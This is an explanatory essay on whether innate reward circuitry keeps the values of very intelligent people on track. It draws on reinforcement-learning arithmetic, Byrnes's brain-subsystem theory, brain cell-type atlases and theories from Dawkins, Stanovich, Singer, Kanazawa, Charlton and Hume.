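# Does innate reward circuitry keep the values of highly intelligent people on track?

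## Innate drives, learned values and intelligence

People are born with innate drives, which are genetically specified tendencies to find some things rewarding, such as food when hungry, and others unpleasant, such as a friend's displeasure. From these drives and their experience, people form values, meaning the things they care about and will work to pursue. The reward circuitry is the set of brain systems that produce reward signals and use them to train behaviour. It includes the hypothalamus and brainstem at the base of the brain, the neurons that release dopamine, and the striatum, which lies beneath the cortex. Nobody has settled whether this circuitry shapes the values of very intelligent people as strongly as it shapes other people's. A strong reasoner can follow an argument to conclusions far removed from food, sex and friendship. History includes many brilliant ascetics and fanatics,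 but also many unintelligent ones, so examples alone can't answer the question.

A hypothetical scholar of forty lives alone by choice, has no children, eats plainly and spends every working hour on a cause such as famine relief in countries she has never visited. Has her reward circuitry kept her on track?

### Three yardsticks

A scholar who forgoes children does badly in genetic fitness, the success of a person's genes in later generations through their own children and those of relatives. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a full sibling's child carries a quarter on average, so she could make up the loss only by bringing about two extra nieces or nephews for each child forgone. She might manage that by supporting her sister's household, but not by sending her money to strangers.

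It is harder to judge how she fares on innate reward than on genetic fitness, because an outsider can't easily see the relevant facts. She has given up sex, parenthood and good dinners, but curiosity is rewarding, and so are the company and admiration of fellow campaigners and the thought of a child who has eaten. Her life may be rich in innate reward or it may be lonely and unrewarding, but her genetic fitness is the same in both cases.

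The remaining standard is whether we would endorse her values as decent, and most people would. If her cause were driving a minority out of the country instead of famine relief, most people would not. The other two assessments need not change much, because she would still have no children and her comrades might admire her just as warmly, giving her much the same innate reward. Conversely, a man who fathers nine children by deceit and abandons them all does very well by genetic fitness but badly by decency. Value drift is a change in someone's values away from a standard, so a claim that it has occurred is meaningful only if the standard is named.

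Innate reward differs from genetic fitness in animals generally, not only in scholars. Adam Marblestone, formerly a research scientist on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, points out in an essay for Asterisk that survival and reproduction would be useless training signals because an animal would be dead, or would already have failed to mate, by the time it learned from them. Animals instead inherit many intermediate rewards, for warmth, play, exploration, social bonding and much else, which led to surviving offspring in the conditions where they evolved.

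Innate rewards can stay the same when conditions change. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. The climate has warmed and the plants' timing has shifted, but the caribou still migrate by day length. Refined sugar and social media create a similar mismatch for people. It takes no special intelligence to follow every innate drive and still leave no descendants, for example by using contraception throughout life.

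### How reward trains a value

The scholar did not inherit a taste for grain-price tables. To see how she could acquire one, it helps to have a rule from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. The rule belongs to a method with the name temporal-difference learning:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the learned value of the present situation, a forecast of the reward still to come. V(next) is the same forecast for the next situation. r is the innate reward arriving now, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The result, δ, is the prediction error. If δ is positive, things have turned out better than forecast, and the learner raises V(now) by a fraction of δ. If δ is negative, the learner lowers V(now).

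Suppose that reading the tables has a value of 4 for her and leads to a finished report with a value of 10. Reading brings no innate reward, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0 + 9 − 4 = 5. If the learner moves a tenth of the way each time, the value of reading rises from 4 to 4.5, then to 4.95, and keeps rising towards 9. She comes to want to do something that brings no innate reward at that moment, because its value derives from what follows. The report's own value may derive from the praise or the relief shipment that followed earlier reports. Through long chains of this kind, an abstract goal can come to matter to an animal whose innate rewards are things like food and company. The rule has some biological support, since Marblestone notes in Asterisk that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel reward-prediction errors.

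The same arithmetic can also lower a value. Suppose finishing a report no longer leads to praise, a shipment or any further step of value. Then δ = 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, and at the same learning rate the value of a report falls to 9, then 8.1, and to less than half its original level after seven disappointments. The value of reading the tables falls too, because it was learned from the value of the report. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes the process in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* as the work of a small demon with access to an agent's desires and its reward signal. If the agent has 10 points of desire for something and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon edits the desire to shrink the gap, without understanding what the desire is about.

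How fast a value fades depends a good deal on what the valued activity leads to. A person might work for a cause in which each stage, such as a meeting or a pamphlet, leads only to another stage of equal value, and none brings any innate reward. Then V(next) equals V(now), δ is only −0.1 times the value, and each round removes 1% of the value, so losing half would take 69 rounds. The only stable value in such a loop is still zero, but the person might take years to get there and would seem devoted to the cause during that time.

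Three views disagree about whether ideals really fade like this. On the first, reasoning can free people from evolved drives, so an ideal that someone has good grounds for can outlast the reward. On the second, ideals seldom go unrewarded in the first place. Byrnes, who holds this view, points to what he calls Sympathy Reward, which people get from thinking that someone they like feels good, and Approval Reward, which they get from thinking that someone they like or admire thinks well of them. The third view traces most values to learning and culture and gives innate drives a much smaller part. An ideal that survives for decades counts against the simple rule only if no reward was arriving, which is hard to establish about another person's life.

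In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of learning that happen all the time. In one, a person learns how the world works and finds plans that satisfy their current desires. In the other, reward changes the desires themselves. If the scholar reads that cash saves more lives than grain and switches her donations, she has changed her behavior but not her values. Intelligence clearly improves the first kind of learning, but its effect on the second is much less obvious.

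### A fixed circuit and a learned concept

In Byrnes's account, one part of the brain supplies reward and another learns from it. The part that learns within a lifetime, which he calls the learning subsystem, consists mainly of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), he estimates that it makes up more than 90% of human brain volume and argues that it is useless to the animal at birth, like a neural network with random starting weights. Its learning algorithms and large-scale wiring are innate, so he does not mean that it is a blank slate. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It supplies innate rewards and reflexes and works from birth.

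The difficulty with this division is explaining how the innate circuit connects to learned concepts. Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He feels shame at once, and the shame depends on an innate reaction. But the steering subsystem contains no representation of a scientist, or of a mistake in neuroscience. Those concepts formed in his cortex during his lifetime, in neurons whose location the genome could not specify.

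Byrnes's answer is a large set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one predicts a particular response of the steering subsystem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he works through the example of fear of spiders in the following steps.

When a small, dark spider skitters across the floor, the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem that responds to crude innate cues, detects the motion and triggers a flinch and a jolt of arousal. The same reflex draws attention to the spider and away from other thoughts. A predictor in the amygdala or striatum receives signals from many cortical neurons and adjusts its connections according to which neurons were active just before the flinch, keeping the connections that help predict it and weakening the rest. After enough of these episodes, its inputs include the neurons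 that represent "spider", which also fire when a person is told that there is a spider on their back. The predictor then triggers the innate reaction, and the person shudders with no spider in view, even though nothing in the brainstem circuit represents English.

On this account, shame works the same way, with cues such as faces and voices in place of skittering. The scholar's discomfort when a colleague she respects calls her work on famine sloppy presumably works this way too.

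The theory also explains how some values could last without fading. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that the brain can switch a predictor's learning on and off while continuing to use its output. Byrnes applies this to compassion in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for destroying a planet of peaceful aliens, too far away for anyone ever to find out. He would refuse, and his explanation is that the predictor behind compassion updates only when the senses detect actual people, so it learns from those encounters and does not unlearn between them. If he is right, the scholar can keep caring about people she will never meet. People can also protect a value by avoiding whatever might retrain it. Byrnes avoids cigarettes for that reason, and a scholar who declines every party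 invitation will not learn how much she would enjoy parties.

### The cell-type evidence

If a large part of the brain runs a few general learning algorithms and a small part stores many separate innate rules, the small part should contain a greater variety of cells. We can check this against several recent brain atlases. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) sorted about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 55 mice into 4,998 clusters, each with a similar pattern of gene activity. The midbrain had the most variety, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla. A second mouse atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023), found 5,322 clusters and a similar ranking. The cortex and related structures have 4 to 15 times the volume of the other major structures,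 and Yao's team sampled far more cells there, but found only a moderate number of clusters. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reported a similar pattern in a human atlas of more than 3,300 cell types, where the hypothalamus and brainstem (which includes the midbrain, pons and medulla) had many more kinds of neuron than the cortex.

Chen and Macosko, who both worked on the first of the mouse atlases, think these results support the division. In their analysis, learning regions grow by adding copies of the same few modules, while in steering regions the number of cell types rises steeply with the number of neurons.

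This is a modest success for the theory. Yao and colleagues also found that clusters in the deep regions resemble one another more closely than those in the cortex do, and that a single cortical area often holds more clusters than a single deep nucleus. That fits poorly with Chen and Macosko's description of steering cell types as highly discrete. Yao's team suggests that the deep regions serve survival, are ancient, and have changed little, while Chen and Macosko describe continuing evolutionary pressure there for new cell types. Most of the detailed counts come from mice. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (2025) found no mouse counterpart for 131 of 413 human neuron clusters, although part of that gap reflects differences in the tissue the two datasets covered.

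A bigger problem is that cell variety could have other causes. Swallowing requires a circuit in the medulla that times the contraction of dozens of muscles and coordinates them with breathing. Chen and Macosko use it to illustrate how much specialised machinery a reflex needs, and hundreds of such reflexes might account for much of the variety without involving reward. Experiments that stimulate cells directly are more relevant. In rodents, activating particular groups of steering cells can produce thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of isolation, and electrical stimulation of the midbrain and hypothalamus in human patients has brought on despair, shame and extreme generosity. Marblestone recounts in Asterisk that songbirds' dopamine neurons signal how well a sung note matches a remembered tutor's song, and that these error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. So a brain can generate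 reward signals by comparing something with a learned model, which is the sort of process Thought Assessors require.

None of this tests the Thought Assessors themselves in people. Marblestone, who supports the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details", and when Patel interviewed him in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* he said it was hard to name the exact next experiment. Byrnes considers the two subsystems and the basic predictors solid, but his specific circuits for social instincts much more speculative. He is also unsure whether most neuroscientists would accept that the cortex learns from scratch. The paper by Chen and Macosko is not independent support, since they thank Byrnes for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing. The broad division is a reasonable working picture, but the wiring that would connect a famine report to an innate reward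 is still a proposal.

Chen and Macosko attribute the growth of general intelligence mostly to the learning subsystem, and they warn that a powerful learner will pursue whatever its reward function specifies, including any mistakes in it. On that reasoning, and contrary to the usual worry, more intelligent people should fit their values to innate reward more closely than others do, and might depart further from genetic fitness or from decency as a result. But the argument concerns the evolution of brains, and cell counts from mice can't show why one living person reasons better than another.

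### What IQ measures, and how to read a correlation

Research on people mostly relies on IQ tests. A typical test asks people to define words, do mental arithmetic, find the missing piece of a pattern, repeat a string of digits backwards, and match symbols quickly. People who do well on one of these tasks tend to do well on the others, and general intelligence is the common factor behind that tendency. The score compares a person with others of the same age, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two people in three fall between 85 and 115. A score of 145 is three standard deviations above the mean, which does not mean 45% more intelligence than average. The tests do not measure what a person wants or how willing they are to act on an argument. That is a serious omission here, because two people can follow the same proof that they ought to give away their savings,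 and only one of them may do it.

Studies usually report the link between IQ and another trait as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. (This r is not the reward in the learning rule.) If the relationship is roughly linear, people who are z standard deviations above the mean on one trait are, on average, r × z standard deviations above the mean on the other.

Suppose the correlation (r) between IQ and the strength of some ordinary desire is −0.2. An IQ of 145 is 3 standard deviations above average, so the best estimate for a person with that IQ is a desire 0.6 standard deviations weaker than average (−0.2 × 3 = −0.6). That is a noticeable difference between groups, but it is of little use for predicting how an individual feels, because only 4% of the variation in the desire (the square of r) goes with IQ. People at IQ 145 would differ among themselves almost as much as people in general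 do, with a standard deviation of 0.98 instead of 1. If the desire follows a bell curve, about 27% of them would still feel it more strongly than average.

The same weak correlation makes a larger proportional difference at the extremes than near the middle. If only people at least two standard deviations below the mean count as nearly free of the desire, they make up 2.3% of the whole population but would make up about 7.6% of people with an IQ of 145. So unworldly people could be unusually common among the very intelligent even though the great majority of very intelligent people are not unworldly.

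A correlation between higher intelligence and a weaker desire does not show that reasoning weakened the desire. Intelligent people also stay longer in education, earn more and mix with one another, and any of these could have weakened it. Comparing siblings who differ in IQ removes some of the influence of family background, but not the effect of schooling that only one sibling had. The straight-line relationship is also an assumption, and it is weakest at the very high scores that matter most here. Roughly one person in 740 scores above 145, so a survey of 5,000 people will contain about seven of them, and most claims about people with such high scores are extrapolated from ordinary people.

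## The view that reasoning frees people from evolved drives

If very intelligent people have unusual values, one explanation is that reasoning lets a person notice an evolved drive, judge it and act against it. Richard Dawkins, Keith Stanovich and Peter Singer welcome that possibility. Satoshi Kanazawa, Bruce Charlton and the blogger bhauth describe something similar and see it, to varying degrees, as a handicap.

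### Acting against the genes' interests

A honeybee dies when it stings an intruder to protect its hive, but the genes behind the sting spread because the relatives it saves carry copies of them. Dawkins argued from such cases in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that animals are machines for preserving genes, and ended with a call to "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". He thought people could do this because they can foresee where an impulse leads and refuse to follow it. His everyday example was contraception.

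Couples who use contraception limit the spread of their genes, but they still enjoy sex, so they aren't defying their innate drives. People with cheap contraception have fewer children than they could feed, which supports Dawkins's claim that humans can rebel against their genes. But people at every level of intelligence use contraception, so this is little evidence about whether stronger reasoners rebel more.

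Stanovich (2004), a psychologist of reasoning, turned the call into a programme of self-improvement in *The Robot's Rebellion*. He treats people as hosts for two kinds of replicator, genes and memes (ideas and habits that spread by imitation). Both can spread whether or not they benefit the host. On his account, the brain has many autonomous systems that respond quickly without deliberation, and a slower analytic system that can hold a response back while the person considers alternatives. Someone who sees a second dessert wants it at once, because ancestors who ate sugar whenever they found it survived lean seasons. The analytic system lets the diner pause, remember a wish to reach eighty in good health, and weigh that wish against the dessert.

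Stanovich judges goals by the person's own considered interests, so he thinks people should override goals that serve the genes but harm the person. This standard is closer to decency than to fitness or innate reward, but it differs from decency because a well-considered life can still be selfish. In *Two-Track Minds*, a sympathetic review, de Sousa (2004) grants the Pope's claim that condoms are against nature but does not accept it as a reason to avoid them.

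The theory is only partly about IQ. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, illustrates this with a puzzle from a later book by Stanovich. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Almost anyone can follow this reasoning, but many clever people never attempt it. Stanovich holds that dispositions such as the willingness to think a problem through matter at least as much to rational thought as intelligence does. If his account is right, then among people with equal IQs, those more inclined to check their first reaction should give in less often to desires they later regret.

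In *Rebelling Against Our Genes* (2007), a review of Stanovich's *The Robot's Rebellion*, a blogger describes hoping for a vision of complete freedom from the genes and finding mostly advice on avoiding known errors of judgement. Another review, also titled *The Robot's Rebellion*, suggests that the rebellion may itself express genetic and memetic imperatives. The diner's wish to reach eighty has its own history of reward, and without some such wish the diner would have no motive to refuse the dessert. Stanovich can accept this, since he expects self-examination to continue without reaching a final stopping point. But it considerably weakens the claim that reasoning frees people from evolved drives. People would need some evolved motives to have any purpose in reasoning, and reasoning would let some of those motives overrule others after a better look at the consequences.

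Stanovich also warns that people can escape the control of their genes only to fall under the control of memes. On this view, a brilliant fanatic has questioned family loyalty and sexual desire but not the creed that replaced them. This is a fair description of some fanatics, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute any bad result of reasoning to too little reasoning.

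### From local loyalty to impartial concern

Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), makes the bolder claim that reasoning can extend a person's concern to strangers. Singer is an Australian moral philosopher, and Scaruffi (2015), in *Peter Singer*, describes the book as a response to Edward Wilson's *Sociobiology*. Singer accepts the biologists' starting point, that altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect kin and members of one's community. From there his argument runs roughly as follows:

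1. People who live in groups and can talk ask one another to justify what they do.
2. "It benefits me" gives the rest of the group no reason to accept an action. A justification addressed to all of them must count the speaker's interests for no more than anyone else's.
3. Anyone who accepts this can ask why it should apply only within the group. From a neutral standpoint, the fact that someone belongs to my tribe looks as arbitrary as the fact that someone is me.
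4. No other difference between members and outsiders justifies giving less weight to an outsider's similar interests.
5. Therefore an ethical decision must give equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects.

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which people step onto without knowing how far it will carry them. They don't have to want the conclusion to start reasoning. A hunter who claims the larger share of an antelope because he killed it is only trying to win a quarrel, but by giving that reason he commits himself to giving way when his neighbour makes the next kill. Singer's own reasoning leads him to consider the interests of animals too.

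The steps from the group to everyone are the most doubtful. A father can consistently hold that all parents should put their own children first. He applies one rule to everybody, and he can defend it to strangers because it gives them the same permission. Singer answers that even this rule needs a justification in terms of everyone's interests, such as that children do better when their own parents look after them. The father can reply that it needs no such justification, and it is hard to see how consistency alone could prove him wrong.

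A sound argument would also have to move people to act. In his essay *The drowning child and the expanding circle*, Singer remarks that few of his students dispute that we ought to save strangers' lives when we can do so with little sacrifice. But an essay on Singer in The New York Review of Books observes that most people accept the duty to rescue a child drowning in front of them and balk when the same principle would require them to do much more for hundreds of distant children. This reluctance might be ordinary selfishness, or it might be a sign that the principle is flawed.

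Singer judges values by what impartial reason defines as decent, so he would count the famine-relief scholar as on track however few descendants she has. His account predicts that people who reason carefully about ethics will come to care about a wider circle of people, and give more to help them, than equally intelligent people who don't. If moral argument changed only what people said, Singer could still be right about what we ought to do, but reasoning would not have freed people from their evolved drives.

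### From solving new problems to holding new values

Concern for strangers is also one of Kanazawa's main examples of a value that intelligence makes more likely, though his explanation doesn't depend on there being a good argument for such concern. Kanazawa, an evolutionary psychologist at the London School of Economics, began with a theory of why intelligence evolved. He argued in *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004) that conditions on the African savanna were so stable that our ancestors hardly needed to think. They ate what tasted good and stayed healthy. Occasionally they faced a problem for which they had no instinct, such as a brush fire started by lightning beside the camp, a drought that killed the usual nuts and berries, or a flood that separated a man from his band. General intelligence, in his account, evolved to deal with these emergencies, and it matters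 everywhere today only because almost everything around us is new. He guessed that his readers would see nothing around them that existed 10,000 years ago except other people.

Intelligence should therefore help with new problems but not with old ones. The Dish's *The Evolution Of Intelligence* (2012) quotes Kanazawa as writing that intelligent people do well at almost everything except "the most important things", such as finding a mate, raising a child and making friends. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had proposed instead that general intelligence arises from many specialised mechanisms working together. Kanazawa takes this to imply that people with high IQs should also be better at choosing mates and catching cheats.

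Reasoning tasks can be used to compare the theories. Most people do badly at testing an abstract rule of the form "if P, then Q", but much better at catching people who break the rule that drinkers must be at least 21. Kanazawa's theory implies that IQ should matter for the abstract task but not for catching rule-breakers. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman disagrees, arguing in Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* that general intelligence helps with reasoning whatever the content.

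Kanazawa extended the theory from ability to values in *Why liberals and atheists are more intelligent* (2010). He proposed that more intelligent people are more likely to adopt preferences that were absent from ancestral life, such as liberalism, atheism and, for men, sexual exclusivity. For familiar values, such as wanting children, marriage, family and friends, he suggested that intelligence may make no difference. He therefore classifies preferences by whether they were part of ancestral life, not by their effect on genetic fitness. Staying up late and listening to instrumental music both count as novel, for example, but neither necessarily leads people to have fewer children.

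The prediction about familiar values has since changed. In *Able But Unwilling*, Yong and Kanazawa (2025) write that more intelligent people do less of what is familiar and usually rewarding, including seeing friends, having sex and having children. A finding that intelligent people want fewer children now supports the hypothesis, though it would have fit the 2010 version poorly. The newer paper also draws on the idea that ambitious, cautious and future-oriented people put off reproduction to invest in themselves. So if intelligent people do have children later, a long education and careful planning could explain it without any taste for novelty.

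Kanazawa's critics object first to his use of the term general intelligence. *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (Borsboom and Dolan, 2006) points out that psychologists infer general intelligence from differences between people, and that no one could discover it by studying a single person. The paper compares it with birth weight, which may affect health, athletic ability and chances of survival but is not a mechanism at work in the body. Kanazawa replied that an adaptation can be universal and still vary, just as everyone walks on two legs but some people run faster than others. *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested* (Penke, Borsboom and colleagues) answers that running speed also depends on the heart and on the will to train, and adds that people seem to use their brains in different ways to reach the same test score.

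Kaufman (2011), in *Satoshi Kanazawa Does Not Speak for All of Evolutionary Psychology*, counted 35 prominent researchers behind that reply, including Steven Pinker and David Buss, though the journal insisted on a much shorter list of authors. They argue convincingly against the claim that IQ measures a single mechanism for handling novelty, but their argument does not show that people with high IQs hold ordinary values. Surveys can address that question.

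Kanazawa must also explain how natural selection could prepare anyone for problems that had never occurred before. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, stresses that selection builds complex adaptations only in response to conditions that recur over many generations. Kanazawa replies that emergencies happened often enough, even though each one was different. Koenigshofer calls this a contradiction, but that seems too harsh. The immune system copes with germs that no ancestor ever met, because infection by unfamiliar germs is itself a recurring problem. But the emergencies must still have had something in common for selection to act on. Koenigshofer suggests abstract relations such as cause, similarity and how things vary together, which are present in nearly every problem. If intelligence evolved to detect those relations, it should help with friends and mates as well as with floods,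 contrary to Kanazawa's most distinctive prediction.

The label "novel" is also imprecise when applied to values. Penke and colleagues complain that Kanazawa defines novelty by exclusion, as whatever our ancestors did not encounter, and ask what is logically correct about being liberal. A Times Higher Education review of his 2012 book, *The Intelligence Paradox*, calls his theoretical concepts "rather vague". Kanazawa counts liberalism as novel because it means caring about unrelated strangers one will never meet. But a nationalist who would die for a country of fifty million is also devoted to strangers, and our ancestors had nothing like a church with a billion members either. Anyone who can choose which feature of a creed to call novel can make the theory fit most survey results.

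Kanazawa argues that intelligence changes people's tastes because intelligent people more readily recognise and understand new things, some of which "are preferences, values, and lifestyles", as quoted in Science 2.0's *Atheists and liberals more intelligent says atheist liberal psychologist*. But understanding something better doesn't necessarily make a person like it more. A good mathematician understands roulette better than most gamblers do and may like it less. Kanazawa's argument explains how intelligent people come to have more options, but not which ones they take up. On the same reasoning, they should adopt unfamiliar cruel creeds as readily as unfamiliar kind ones. Some of his evidence also has more ordinary explanations. He attributes a link between lower intelligence and feeling friendship for television characters to the absence of television on the savanna, but IEET's *Are atheists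 and liberals more "intelligent"?* suggests that intelligent people may just watch less television.

### When analysis replaces social sense

Charlton (2009), in an editorial in Medical Hypotheses, adopted Kanazawa's distinction between old and new problems but drew a gloomier conclusion. He sees high IQ as a habit as well as an ability, and thinks people who are good at abstract analysis use it where they shouldn't. Most people read a colleague's face and tone of voice without effort and guess fairly well what the colleague wants. The "clever silly" who tries to work this out from general principles is ignoring an expert system in favour of a non-expert one. Charlton doesn't know whether such people lack social ability or merely neglect it. Training might help if they neglect it, but he suspects that the bias is innate.

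Misplaced analysis would lead different people to different mistakes, so Charlton offers another explanation for why intellectuals so often agree. Modern societies, he says, sort people by intelligence into schools, jobs and neighbourhoods, where they advertise their cleverness to each other. Physicists can do this by being good at physics, but social scientists study a subject that everyone already understands quite well by instinct, so they have to contradict common sense to stand out. In Charlton's view, this usually means being wrong. His main example is political correctness. He also calls himself a "clever silly" because he absorbed many such ideas when young, and he admits that readers may doubt whether his current views are right.

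One clear advantage of Charlton's theory over Kanazawa's is that it makes a riskier prediction about social judgement. If a large sample of people had to infer others' motives from their behaviour, Kanazawa would expect the highest scorers on IQ tests to do no better than average, and Charlton would expect them to do worse. Cosmides and Tooby's theory, as Kanazawa reads it, implies that they would do better. Charlton expects some complications at the low end, because brain damage can lower both IQ and social ability.

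Charlton judges people by their genetic fitness and by their agreement with common sense. He thinks modern intellectuals fail the first test because they have too few children. The second test comes close to assuming his conclusion, since it treats evolved social instincts as the measure of what is true about society. Charlton notes that Stanovich describes much the same overriding of instinct but regards it as moral progress. The two men differ less about the mechanism than about how to judge its results. Ordinary opinion accepted slavery for long periods, and people who reasoned their way out of that opinion moved away from common sense and became more decent.

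Charlton thinks ideas that come from abstract analysis have little emotional support, so he also predicts that people will hold them weakly and change them often. Very intelligent people who keep to one ideology for forty years are evidence against this, and so, seemingly, is his own complaint that elites enforce their ideas with moral fury. He explains the fury as a defence of status, and he traces the advertising of intelligence to sexual selection. This concedes a lot to the view that reasoning does not escape innate drives, because the intellectuals he describes want to impress their peers, as most people do. *Who are the "Clever Sillies"?* (2015) concedes more by distinguishing the few scholars who originate such ideas, and who resemble artistic geniuses, from the more average academics who adopt them once they are popular. The academics who adopt them may be doing very little abstract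 analysis.

### Could drift limit human intelligence?

If greater intelligence pulled people away from evolved goals, natural selection would at some point stop favouring it. In the post *human intelligence may be alignment-limited* (2023), bhauth conjectures that this is why people are not cleverer. On this account, human intelligence depends on a long childhood during which the mind improves itself, but this also makes people diverge more from their evolved goals. The limit comes where further divergence would reduce fitness more than further ability would increase it.

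Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a gene variant makes its carriers cleverer, so that those who have families raise 3% more children, but one carrier in twenty becomes too absorbed in ideas to have any. Carriers then average 1.03 × 0.95 = 0.98 times the usual number of children, and the variant tends to die out. If only one carrier in fifty were diverted, the figure would be 1.03 × 0.98 = 1.01, and the variant would tend to spread. So selection could halt the rise of intelligence even if nineteen in twenty carriers still raised families, and the conjecture doesn't require most intelligent people to drift.

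The post reaches this conclusion by ruling out a rival theory, that high intelligence requires unusually precise genes, which random mutations keep spoiling. bhauth rejects it because very intelligent people differ so much. Some can't picture objects in three dimensions, for example, and others can't remember faces. But these differences are compatible with the mutation theory. Penke and colleagues think that rare mutations, many of them confined to one person or family, probably account for a good deal of the genetic variation in intelligence, and different mutations could impair different abilities. Even ruling out the mutation theory would not establish drift, because other things could limit intelligence. Large brains need a lot of energy and make childbirth difficult, and selection may not have had time to push intelligence further.

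bhauth also suggests that the body may adjust the length of childhood to its surroundings. Safe conditions and ample food would then bring longer childhoods, a one-time rise in average intelligence and more drift, which might appear as falling fertility or more obsession with hobbies. The post notes the resemblance to some countries today without insisting on it, and adds that such a trade-off in people would be some evidence for a similar one in AI systems. The idea would fail if intelligence rose in a newly prosperous population while people's interest in sex, family and status stayed as strong as before.

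Low birth rates in rich countries are weak support for the conjecture because they depend so heavily on contraception. Whatever limited human intelligence did so mostly before reliable contraception existed, when people who followed the ordinary desire for sex usually had children whether or not they cared about having them. Drift would have left people with fewer descendants then only if it weakened their desire for sex or made them neglect their children or their own survival.

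## The view that ideals are products of innate social drives

Stanovich's diner could refuse dessert only because of another desire. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued more generally, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought we can learn by reasoning that a bridge is unsafe, but that this keeps us off it only if we already want to stay alive. Hume thought people believe otherwise because some strong motives, such as kindness to children, are so calm that they feel like reason. On this view, very intelligent people find better means to what they want and discover more things to want, but their motives have the same sources as everyone else's.

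The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave a modern version of this view in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). In his example, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn them immediately. When asked why, they mention inbreeding or emotional harm, which the story rules out, and many still condemn the pair after running out of reasons. Haidt concluded that a quick feeling usually produces the moral judgment and that reasoning comes afterwards, mostly to defend the judgment to others.

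The standard reply is that reasoning sometimes comes first. The psychologists David Pizarro and Paul Bloom argued in 2003 that people can shape their later intuitions by choosing what to think about and which situations to enter. Someone who gives up meat because of an argument may come to find it disgusting as a result of that earlier reasoning. Haidt had allowed for some such cases, but he expected reasoning to overturn an intuition only rarely, mainly when the intuition was weak and the person had plenty of mental capacity. Very intelligent people might therefore be an exception.

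The reply is weaker against Hume, who was concerned with where motives come from, not which thought occurs first. He could answer that the argument about meat persuaded only people who already cared about animals' suffering. But if every motive counts as a passion, no observation could prove Hume wrong. Byrnes's theory is more specific, because he names particular innate drives and proposes a circuit that produces them.

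### One circuit, four rewards

In Byrnes's account, most ideals depend on Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and both come from a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes how this circuit might work. Suppose a colleague, Zoe, walks into the room looking miserable.

1. Innate detectors in the observer's brainstem respond to Zoe's face, walk or voice and switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about a person". A learned predictor can also switch the signal on when somebody merely mentions Zoe.
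2. The signal draws attention away from the observer's own body for a fraction of a second. If the cortex represents a feeling at that moment, it is therefore likely to be the one that Zoe seems to have.
3. Another predictor has learned from the observer's own experience which thoughts go with displeasure. It responds to the thought of Zoe's misery, and because the "person" signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the response as information about Zoe. The predictor doesn't learn from this moment. If it did, it would soon learn that other people's misery doesn't hurt.
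4. The steering subsystem issues a reward, which can be negative. Its sign depends on whether the observer sees Zoe as a friend or an enemy. Its size depends on a brief jump in arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake in dealing with her.

In simplified form, the reward is s × a × f, where f is what the other person seems to feel, a is the observer's arousal, and s is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Suppose a neighbour and a boss both look unhappy (f = −4), and the observer likes them equally (s = 0.5). If the observer's arousal is 1 with the neighbour and 3 with the boss, the reward is −2 for the neighbour's unhappiness and −6 for the boss's. For the same unhappiness in a rival, with s = −0.5 and arousal of 3, the reward is +6. The formula fails at very high arousal, which Byrnes thinks is unpleasant in itself.

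Nothing in this circuit refers to admiration. Byrnes derives the wish for admiration from the moments at which the circuit is most active. The detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us or says hello, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about us. The circuit therefore gives much of its reward when people feel good while thinking about us, and we learn to want them to. *Social drives 1* (2025) sets out four kinds of reward that result:

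| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

One circuit produces both sympathy and the desire for approval, but the balance between them can differ from person to person. On this view, someone who barely notices faces in a crowd but reacts strongly to eye contact would care more about admiration than about other people's welfare. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people show the opposite balance, because they notice people readily but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it.

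Nobody has found this circuit. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and others in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they felt friendly towards. He admits that a simpler mechanism, such as an innate liking for the squeak of a happy rat, could explain both results. He proposes looking for the circuit by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its signals go and studying each destination.

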